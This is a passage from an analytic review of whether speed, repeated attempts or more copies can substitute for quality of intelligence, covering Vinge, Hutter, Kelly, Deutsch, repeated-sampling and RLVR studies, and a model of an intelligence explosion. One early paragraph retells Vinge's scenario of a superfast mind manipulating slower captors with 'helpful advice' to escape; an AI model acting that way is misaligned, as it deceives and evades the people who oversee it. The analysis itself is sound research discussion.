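Gains in speed and intelligence would also reinforce each other. In Chalmers's example, each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the four years are over, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as the first ones and 2.6 times as intelligent, if we had a scale on which such ratios made sense. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would eventually stop the process, but he thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near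 them. The example also assumes that only design takes time. If a new chip factory takes three years to build, faster designers will spend most of that time waiting.

Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence. Whether that is reasonable depends on how intelligence is measured. In the Legg-Hutter measure, the environment waits for each action, so two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second per action and the other takes a century. Russell and Subramanian's measure does reward speed when the environment changes while the agent is thinking, as with their mail sorter, where letters keep arriving while the program runs.

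### A thousand years as a dog

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives the best-known example of speed without quality, a mind like ours that runs faster. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, calls such a mind "weakly superhuman" but thinks it could still be dangerous. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argues that within a few years of the prisoner's time, or a minute or two of the captors' time, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would lead to an escape.

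But he expected "strong superhumanity" to be something more. To explain why, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life, and he clearly expected the answer to be no.

If running a mind faster doesn't make it more intelligent, the reason is that a faster clock doesn't change what the mind would do with any given experience, but only produces the result sooner. A dog sped up a thousand times would work out in one year what would otherwise take it a thousand, but it still wouldn't work out anything that it would never have worked out at normal speed. The same is true of a tic-tac-toe program that always marks the first empty square, which is simple enough for us to be certain that speed won't improve its play.

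Vinge's dog example shows that speed alone is not enough for some minds on some tasks. The same dog might still benefit from more time on a problem within its abilities, such as getting a ball out from under a sofa. The example also doesn't show that humans face a similar barrier. That would require an insight that no human could reach in any amount of time, and Vinge doesn't give one. He also says that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be a different matter at high speed. Rewiring changes the program, and the new program may make far better use of the time.

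Hutter draws a similar comparison between actual species. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs aren't merely faster worms. He admits that we can't say exactly what makes the difference, but the comparison is still good evidence that quality of thought can vary a great deal while speed stays about the same.

### Speeding up the agent, the world or both

A speed-up is always relative to something. Hutter considers an agent interacting with an environment and asks what happens if we speed up either or both.

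| What runs faster | From the agent's point of view | By a clock outside |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment | Nothing changes | The same decisions come sooner |
| Environment only | More happens between one action and the next, so decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned | The agent receives more information per second |
| Agent only | The world slows down, so decisions are better reasoned but less well informed | The agent does more thinking per second |

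He illustrates the first case with a society of software minds in a simulated world. If the computer's owner doubles its speed, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so nobody inside can tell. If the inhabitants had a window onto the real world, people outside would appear "slower (but not dumber)" to them. Those people would see events in the simulated society happen too fast to follow.

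For a while, the outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, which suggests a test for telling speed from quality. A slow enough replay should make sense to us if the minds inside differ from ours only in speed, but if they are also better thinkers, we might watch every step and still not understand why they took it. Hutter says that we would understand the replay if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, but he considers that unlikely.

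Speeding up only the environment is equivalent to slowing down the agent. Hutter compares it to having very slow colleagues who suddenly start answering immediately. You would get more done and base your decisions on more information, but at some point the information would arrive faster than you could use it. An agent with limited compute can't search through everything it has access to, let alone think about it.

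The third case, in which only the agent speeds up, is the closest to a superfast AI in our world. The agent can think about each observation for longer, which should improve its decisions, but events in the world happen no faster than before. At 10,000 times human speed, a day would feel like 27 years to the agent, and a week-long laboratory test would feel like 190 years. Hutter says that the agent "becomes deprived of information". He suspects that there is a limit to how much any agent can do with a given amount of information, though he finds this much less clear than the limit in the previous case.

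He is right to be cautious, because the limit varies with the task. In chess, the rules and the position contain everything a player needs to find the best move, so more thinking can keep improving the choice for longer than the universe will last. In medicine, the existing data may fit five explanations of a disease. Once the agent has identified them and chosen the experiment that would best distinguish between them, it can do little more until the result arrives.

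### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. If an AI smarter than any human appeared on 12 February 2045, he predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Researchers need new experiments on living things, and those take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than real cells, but scientists still have to check them against real cells.

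Kelly expects a superhuman AI to accelerate science and to ask questions that no human would ask, but he argues that the speed of real-world processes will often limit how fast it can make progress.

A simple calculation supports him on speed. Suppose a research project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 10,000 times as fast and run the same experiments, the thinking takes three and a half hours, but the project still takes six years.

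*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, objects that the number and duration of the experiments aren't fixed. A better mind might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. It could also run many experiments at once, as laboratories already do with robots that test large numbers of chemicals, and it could look for quicker ways to get the same information.

Suppose we have to find a hidden number between 1 and 1,024 by running experiments, each of which takes a day and answers one yes-or-no question about the number. Asking about the numbers one by one would take about 512 days on average, and someone who asked the same questions but thought a million times as fast would save almost no time. A better strategy is to ask each time whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range, which takes ten days. With ten laboratories, we could write the number in binary and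 ask about all ten digits on the same day. But no strategy can guarantee success with fewer than ten answers, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

In this example, better thinking reduces 512 days to one, the kind of gain that *Think Twice* describes. It can't reduce the time to zero, which is Kelly's point. The fast but poor thinker spends its 512 days waiting for answers. If it uses some of that time to look for a better way to ask, it may discover the halving strategy and become a better experimenter because of its speed.

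It is harder to say how far real science resembles this example. *Think Twice* points to inventions that came long after people had what they needed. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783. People made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, yet the microscope is only a few centuries old. These cases suggest that thinking was sometimes the bottleneck, but hindsight makes them weaker evidence, since we remember the ideas that worked and forget how many others people would have had to try.

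The post's other main example is weaker. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. But the participants already knew Napoleon's face, and choosing one face from a thousand familiar ones takes only about 10 bits. The example shows how much people can infer from a little new data when they have prior knowledge. A scientist investigating an unknown disease may have no such knowledge.

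Recent AI achievements fit Kelly's account fairly well. Genewein and colleagues list several that were possible only with a great deal of compute. AI systems have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In mathematics and software, a computer can check much of the work about as quickly as an AI system can produce it. The list also includes a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, but its proposals still need tests in laboratories and on patients. Kelly's examples all needed real-world tests too, and his argument has little bearing on mathematics or software.

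### The argument from universality

Another argument leads to almost the opposite conclusion, that no other mind could be better than ours in any way except speed and memory. It starts from the theory of computation:

1. Everything a mind does, it does by computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. A human with a pencil and enough paper can follow the steps of a universal computer.
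4. A human with enough time and paper can therefore carry out any computation that a superior mind can.
5. So a superior mind can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can get more of both by using computers.

The physicist David Deutsch is its best-known defender. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his response to the suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If we lack only speed and memory, he writes, we can understand those aspects with the help of computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. He quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Deutsch also says he used quantum theory to prove the universality of computation in the 1980s, according to *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*.

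The argument is a good answer to Vinge. A human can follow written instructions for running a universal computer, but a dog can't, however much time it has. So dogs and humans could differ in kind, while humans and any superior mind would differ only in degree. If Deutsch is right, we could eventually understand any superior mind's thinking by replaying it slowly enough.

Someone who denies that minds compute will reject the first premise. But the most serious problems are in the move from the fourth step to the fifth, and they remain even if the first four steps are true.

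Being able to follow a program doesn't mean being able to come up with it. If a monkey were given a universal computer faster than physics allows, it might know that it wants unlimited bananas, but it would have no idea how to write a program that would help it get them. A human would do much better but would have the same difficulty with harder goals, because the computer does nothing useful until somebody decides what it should run. The argument shows that a person could carry out a superior mind's program if someone supplied it, but coming up with the program may be exactly what the superior mind is better at.

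A defender can reply that a human doesn't need to come up with the program, because a person with paper could test every program in order of length. But even programs of only 50 characters are too numerous for this, as the calculation for AIXItl showed. The person would also need a test that recognises the right program.

In one literacy survey, more than a fifth of Americans couldn't reliably do things like find the expiry date on a driver's licence. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing if they had wanted to. If not, the host suggested, then not all humans are universal explainers. We could teach many of them to follow the steps of a simple computer, but inventing the theory is much harder.

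Limited memory may also limit the quality of thought. One objection in the discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* is that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory and must be completely reprogrammable, and human brains meet neither requirement. Some theories may therefore be too large for us to hold. Paper adds storage, but a person who can keep only a few items in mind at once may never notice a pattern that runs through ten thousand pages.

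Even with the right program and enough paper, nobody could do the work by hand in a lifetime. The 100-billion-parameter language model from earlier needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. A person who did one operation every second, without sleeping or making mistakes, would take more than 6,000 years to produce the first token. At 1,000 parameters per page, the model alone would fill 200,000 books of 500 pages. The person might also finish with no idea what the answer meant or why it was right.

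Deutsch would tell the person to use a computer. That solves the problem of speed, but if the computer does nearly all the thinking, the result isn't evidence of what the human mind can do. Hutter expects that if people extended their brains with ever more powerful machines, the artificial part would grow until the biological part became superfluous. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) predicts the same for humans who merge with an AI system. It also denies universality, claiming that humans can't emulate some algorithms that computers run. That claim is false if humans have unlimited time and paper, but it is obviously true within a human lifetime.

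Kelly makes a similar objection in The Technium, arguing that all computation is equivalent only if we ignore limits on time and memory, which every real machine has. He then claims that very human-like thought would need something like living tissue, but that doesn't follow, because a different material may make some computations slower without making them too slow to be useful.

### Twice as fast, or a better search

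Some differences in speed are so large that it is misleading to call them "only" differences in speed. Suppose a planner has ten options at every step. A simple method examines every possible sequence, so looking n steps ahead means examining 10ⁿ sequences. A second method uses better judgement to narrow the options to three at each step, which leaves 3ⁿ sequences. It takes a thousand times as long on each one, examining a million sequences per second while the simple method examines a billion.

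| Steps ahead | Simple method | Simple method, twice as fast | Selective method | Speed-up the simple method needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 ms | 0.005 ms | 0.08 ms | none |
| 8 | 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 0.007 s | 15 times |
| 12 | 17 minutes | 8 minutes | 0.5 s | 1,900 times |
| 16 | 116 days | 58 days | 43 s | 230,000 times |
| 20 | 3,200 years | 1,600 years | 58 minutes | 29 million times |
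| 30 | 32 trillion years | 16 trillion years | 6.5 years | 4.9 trillion times |

For plans of up to five steps, the simple method is faster. At eight steps, it would need modestly faster hardware to catch up. Each further step multiplies the speed-up it needs by 3.3, and doubling its speed extends its plans by only 0.3 steps in the same time.

If conventional chips reached the Landauer limit and the whole gain of about 3 million times went into speed, the simple method could keep up with the selective method running on today's chips for up to 18 steps. At 20 steps, it would fall behind. More electricity and more chips would help it go a little further, but by 30 steps it would need to be trillions of times as fast.

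The selective method's search also grows exponentially, and looking 40 steps ahead would take it about 385,000 years. It also depends on good judgement. If the best option is often among the seven it ignores, it will produce bad plans quickly. But for problems that require looking about 20 to 30 steps ahead, it takes hours to years, while the simple method would take too long to be useful. Anyone who saw only the results would say that the selective planner could do something the other couldn't.

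A defender of universality could correctly say that both planners compute the same kind of thing and differ only in speed, but this would hold even if the slower one needed longer than the age of the universe. Bostrom's definition avoids the dispute because it refers to tasks that humans can't do *in practice*. A mind can be of higher quality in that sense even if a human with unlimited paper could, in principle, do everything it does.

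### When speed becomes quality

The same definition also supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a proof would take one mathematician 10,000 years of concentrated work. No human lives long enough to finish it alone, but an emulation of that mathematician running 10,000 times as fast could finish it in a year. The emulation would do something no individual human can do, even though a human could have had every one of its thoughts. This is presumably why Hutter finds it hard to separate speed from intelligence clearly.

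Speeding up a mind lets it solve new problems only if the slower mind had some chance of solving them. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, success takes 1/p attempts on average. A mind with one chance in a million per attempt will usually fail for a lifetime. If it runs a million times as fast, it will succeed, on average, in the time one attempt used to take. If p is 10⁻³⁰, the same speed-up still leaves an average wait 10²⁴ times as long as that. If p is zero, as it probably is for a dog trying to prove Pythagoras's theorem, speed makes no difference.

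The attempts also have to differ. A program that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from more attempts, and a person who has misunderstood a problem may spend years elaborating the same wrong idea. Someone or something must then recognise the right answer among the failures. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, so a million attempts are worth making even if only one is correct. But a plan for preventing the next financial crisis may take decades to test, so if a fast thinker produced a million such plans, we would still have to choose one.

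## Experiments on replacing quality with time or numbers

A language model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and give a different solution each time, because it chooses its tokens partly at random. This lets researchers measure how many attempts a weak model needs to match one attempt by a stronger model. They can also make a model think for longer and see whether its answers improve.

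### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with repeated attempts. Two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each made 10,000 attempts at every problem in four sets covering school mathematics, harder mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, made 250 attempts at each problem in a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which contains real problem reports from software projects. All attempts at the same problem started from the same prompt, and none could use the results of the others.

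The main measure was coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. It is also called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Coverage rose on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time used stronger models and solved 43% with one attempt. With 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on the harder mathematics problems.

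If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. When p is 0.01%, the model needs 10,000 attempts for the same 63%. A set of problems usually contains both kinds and many in between, so coverage rises gradually as k grows. In many cases it rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of k. Brown and colleagues fitted the formula coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b). It works for most models and tasks, but it is less exact than the scaling laws for training and fits the smaller Llama model's results on formal proofs badly.

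They also plotted coverage against the logarithm of k and found that models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape on the same task, but shifted sideways. On a logarithmic axis, that shift means multiplying k by a constant, which is roughly the number of attempts a smaller model needs to match one attempt by a larger one. If that number is 20, the smaller model needs about 200 attempts to match ten by the larger one.

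How well extra attempts make up for a weaker model depends heavily on the task. With the same number of inference FLOP, the 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on both mathematics sets and on formal proofs, but on programming contests the larger model was almost always the better choice. The Pythia models solved no contest problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that their training text contained too little code. In theory even these models would succeed eventually, because they give every possible text some probability, but nobody could run the number of attempts required.

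When extra attempts make up for lower quality, a cheaper model can solve as many problems as a more expensive one for less money. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

All these figures assume that somebody can tell which attempt is right. A computer can run tests on a program or check a formal proof, but the mathematics word problems had no such check. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the smaller Llama model's coverage on the harder mathematics problems from 82.9% to 98.4%, but it raised the share answered correctly using the best selection method only from 40.5%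 to 41.4%.

Voting fails on hard problems because a right answer that appears in 1% of attempts loses to any mistake that appears in 5%. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the explanations behind correct answers to the school problems and found that over 90% were logically valid, so most of the right answers were not lucky guesses. The model could often produce a good solution but had no way to recognise it. Coverage therefore measures what a model could achieve with a perfect judge, and for many tasks judging well also takes a lot of intelligence.

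### When wrong answers pass the test

Even an automatic check can accept wrong answers. One programming task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests used only whole numbers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass the usual tests are wrong. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in one set and 50 for each task in another, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed the usual ones. Programs by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, so passing the usual tests was weaker evidence that they were right.

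This puts a limit on what repeated attempts can achieve. A weak model can never catch up with a strong one if

P(strong model's first attempt is right) > P(weak model's program is right, given that it passes the tests)

For example, suppose 80% of the weak model's passing programs are right, and the strong model is right on 90% of its first attempts. With enough attempts, the weak model will produce a passing program for every task, but only 80% of those programs will be right. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited compute.

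They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty program that passed the tests a value of −4, a rough estimate of the harm bugs do. Even with free compute, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. More attempts became harmful because the models solved the easy tasks almost immediately, and programs that passed the tests on the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for bugs was high enough, the best policy was not to use the model at all.

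The limit depends on both the model and its tests. Better tests raise it, and a reliable proof checker removes it, because every proof the checker accepts is valid. The experiment used simple programming tasks and human-written tests. A model that writes its own tests may do worse, because those tests can also reject correct programs.

### What training adds to many attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the part of post-training that rewards a model for answers a computer can check. If the base model (the model before this training) could already find the same solutions given enough attempts, RLVR would mostly reduce the number of attempts needed and would not make new problems solvable.

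In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

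An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve on average and still fall behind. The middle columns give the chance of success on each attempt.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, which it could already solve within 256 attempts. It now solves problem B so rarely that 256 attempts usually aren't enough.

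The base models do not seem to have relied only on guessing. Guessing could work on AIME, the American mathematics competition that supplied some of the problems, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. For the base model, five of the six clear cases included at least one valid solution. This is a small sample, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and passing a full set of tests by guesswork is almost impossible.

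The trained model's solutions were also ones the base model already considered fairly likely, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised coverage at every number of attempts. So the base model's coverage doesn't limit every kind of training, and the stronger model supplied something that the small model's own attempts had not.

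In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues dispute the conclusion that RLVR teaches nothing new. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around 1 in 8, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can hardly improve the result with 256 attempts, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so worsen its results on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, the success rate with one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the rate with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

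During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the decline in coverage isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that training creates new abilities. Some of the problems the base model failed may only have been very hard for it, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

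*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a mathematical model. The paper treats a language model as a fixed collection of strategies, each with a probability of use, and training as moving probability towards the strategies that succeed most often. Because the probabilities add up to 1, one strategy can gain only if others lose. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, any improvement in the average first attempt must make the model worse at something. The base model is certain to overtake the trained one at large k if the hardest problems depend only on strategies with below-average success.

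The theorem is useful because it states when the reversal has to happen. But Liu also claims that reinforcement can't widen the range of problems a model can solve, and that follows largely from assuming a fixed list of strategies. The theory doesn't cover a model that discovers or improves a strategy during training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that training a model to be more reliable at familiar steps can let it solve problems it could not solve before, because errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 500-step solution about once in 140 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed about once in 150. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now easily solve the problem with repeated attempts. The same training could therefore look like a sharpening of existing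 skills on short problems and like a new ability on long ones.

Other studies look beyond final answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models represent arithmetic errors internally, and concludes that RLVR changes their outputs but not those representations. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that RLVR mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

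Whether or not RLVR gives models new abilities, the experiments all show that a few hundred attempts by a base model can often match one attempt by a trained model on problems of this size. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that losing rare successes makes repeated attempts less useful, because extra attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. These results don't show that small models could match the largest ones by trying often enough. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RLVR would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

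### Steps that have to follow one another

Repeated attempts can run at the same time on different chips, but the steps of some calculations have to run in order. One example is to square a number, keep only the remainder after dividing by some very large number N, and repeat this on the result a billion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a million computers would finish hardly any sooner than one. Cryptographers use this calculation to lock a message for a chosen length of time, which works because nobody knows a shortcut that doesn't require the factors of N.

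Adding up a billion numbers is very different. A million computers can add a thousand numbers each and then combine their totals in pairs, which takes only 20 more rounds. In general, if a calculation has W steps in total and its longest chain of dependent steps has length D, then n computers need a time of at least

the larger of W / n and D

Once n is large enough, more computers don't help, and only a faster computer or a method with a shorter chain does.

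*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many tasks in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning contain long chains of dependent steps, so AI developers need to increase serial compute as well as parallel compute. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers. Making the layers wider adds parallel operations but doesn't lengthen the chain. Writing out intermediate steps does lengthen it, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. A model that has to answer immediately may therefore fail at a problem it could solve by writing out the steps.

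Computer scientists widely believe that some problems are inherently serial, but they haven't proved it. A problem can also look serial until somebody finds a shortcut. We could simulate a single planet's orbit one small step at a time, but Kepler's laws let us calculate its position a thousand years from now directly. With three bodies of similar mass, we generally have to simulate the motion step by step. The hypothesis is therefore convincing for particular calculations, but it doesn't establish what share of useful intellectual work is like them.

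### Thinking for longer

A longer chain of thought lets a model take more serial steps and gives it a chance to notice mistakes. OpenAI's o1 did better the longer it thought. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a smaller version of this effect with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 worked solutions. When the model tried to stop thinking, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. Adding the word too many times made the model repeat itself.

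Longer thinking can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find such cases. In one, the model is told that a person has an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit, and asked how many fruits there are. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to be distracted by the extra information as they thought longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were better at ignoring distractions but relied too much on similarities to familiar problems. The researchers chose tasks where they expected longer thinking to hurt, so the results don't show how often it does in ordinary use.

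A simple calculation shows how the same habit of rethinking can help one model and harm another. Suppose each round of review corrects 10% of a model's wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. After many rounds, its accuracy will settle where the two effects balance:

10 / (10 + 5) = 67%

A model that starts at 50% will improve, and one that starts at 80% will get worse. Both level off at 67%, however long they continue. To get beyond that, a model has to become better at telling good changes from bad ones, so extra time can't fully replace good judgement.

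Equal budgets give a clearer comparison between models. In FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics test that Epoch AI ran in September 2026, the models had equal budgets and only one solved any problem, so a larger budget during the test can't explain its success. That model may have been trained with more compute, and the others might have solved something with a budget a thousand times as large. Still, we would expect this result if differences in quality matter most on very hard problems, where a weaker model's chance of success per attempt is close to zero.

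### Two chess champions against the World

Chess games between a champion and a crowd are a human version of the experiment. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. They had a day for every move, and four young experts recommended moves to them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen drew a similar game against about 143,000 people on Chess.com. They played freestyle chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, so neither side could rely much on memorised openings.

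Both crowds played far better than their average member could have. By Elo's formula, a player rated 1,500 has an expected score of about 0.04% against Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882. If 143,000 such players each played him separately, they would score about 50 points in total, because many attempts produce a few successes. But in one shared game, the crowd has to find a good move every turn.

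A vote is useful only if enough voters are right. Suppose 101 people choose between two moves, and each has an independent 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the better move looks like a mistake, the majority will be right 2% of the time. Adding voters moves the majority's accuracy closer to 100% in the first case and closer to zero in the second. Discussion can change this, because a player who would never have found a move may recognise its strength once somebody explains it.

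These games are poor evidence that many weak minds add up to a strong one, because strong players took part on the crowd's side and the others could follow their advice. Each match was also just one game, and draws are common at the highest level. Still, the two results suggest that a crowd's performance depends heavily on whether its members can find and follow their best analysts.

### More copies or more kinds of work

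Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for ten years, developers could run ten billion AI instances for each one they can run today. How much this would speed up research depends on which parts of the work the copies can't do.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to economic models that treat researchers as interchangeable units. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He divides research into many tasks and treats two kinds of AI progress separately:

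- Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks.

Better efficiency has the same effect as more copies. The tasks complement each other, so doing one of them extremely well only partly makes up for doing another badly. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how far it does. At σ = 0 it doesn't help at all, and larger values make it easier to work around a bottleneck. With L human researchers and an amount X of AI labour, measured in the number of researchers it equals, research capacity is

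R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds as long as the AI tasks have at least as much labour per task as the human ones. As X grows without limit, the first term disappears and leaves

maximum R = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which makes the exponent 1/0.39, or about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited compute raises research capacity to 2^2.56, or about 6 times what the humans could do alone. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is 10^2.56, or about 366 times. The table also gives results for finite amounts of AI labour.

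| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 100 times the human researchers | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 315 | 366 |
| 99% | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

In this model, adding copies of an AI can't make up for abilities it lacks, but the copies become more useful with each ability it gains. When AI can do only half of the work, almost all the benefit comes from the first hundred copies per researcher, and adding millions more changes very little because the remaining human tasks limit output. When AI can do 99% of the work, going from 100 to 10,000 copies per researcher raises output 77-fold.

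The multiples depend strongly on σ, and Tadepalli says no direct estimate of it exists. He takes 0.61 from the GATE model and considers values from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is 10 times the human level at σ = 0 but about 760,000 times at σ = 0.83. The figure of 366 therefore illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast.

He uses the model to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. That would require both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency must at least double, and so must the maximum research capacity that AI's current capability allows. He estimates the returns as the number of doublings that each doubling of research effort brings:

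- Efficiency returns are 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.
- Capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only slightly above. When Tadepalli drew random values from the ranges for all his inputs, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

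The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer. By his figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. In METR's data, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. But the horizon doesn't distinguish routine tasks from ones that need an unusual idea, so the true share of automated work could be lower.

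Other simplifications affect how well the model answers the question about quality. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but omits the compute they need for experiments, which could become a serious bottleneck. It also assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks. Many students do not equal one Radford across research as a whole in the model, but they can within each task, where better work counts as more work. An AI system with far better judgement than any human about which experiments to run would therefore appear only as a more efficient one.

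## How much more is obtained from the same compute

In Tadepalli's model, whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips depends mostly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five of his other inputs would remove 24%. Published estimates also disagree most about this input. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the error bars of the main estimates for a related rate, how fast training becomes more efficient, run from about 1.1 times a year to 300 times.

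### Holding the result fixed

The best-known early measurement of algorithmic efficiency, the compute needed for a fixed result, starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared it with later networks that recognised images equally well. By 2019, training such a network took 44 times less compute. Spread evenly over seven years, that is

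44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7 times less compute each year

Computer chips that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period, so software contributed more than hardware.

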